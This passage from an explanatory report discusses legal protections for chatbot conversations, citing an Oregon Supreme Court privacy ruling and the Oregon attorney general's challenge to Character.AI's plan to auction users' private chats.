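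Courts may limit how the police can use such records. Oregon's Supreme Court ruled in March 2026 that people do not give up their constitutional right to privacy by accepting terms of service that allow police investigations, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court reverses child sexual abuse conviction on privacy grounds* (2026). The case was about a man's internet activity on a restaurant's network. The same reasoning could protect conversations with a chatbot, but the ruling does not bind courts outside Oregon.

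A chatbot company might also sell its users' conversations. In November 2026, Oregon's attorney general challenged a plan by Character.AI, whose users chat with artificial characters, to auction the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *All Oregon DOJ News*, the sale would not require the buyer to protect the chats. If companies can sell chats on those terms, a private intelligence firm could buy the kind of information that TigerSwan needed infiltrators to collect.
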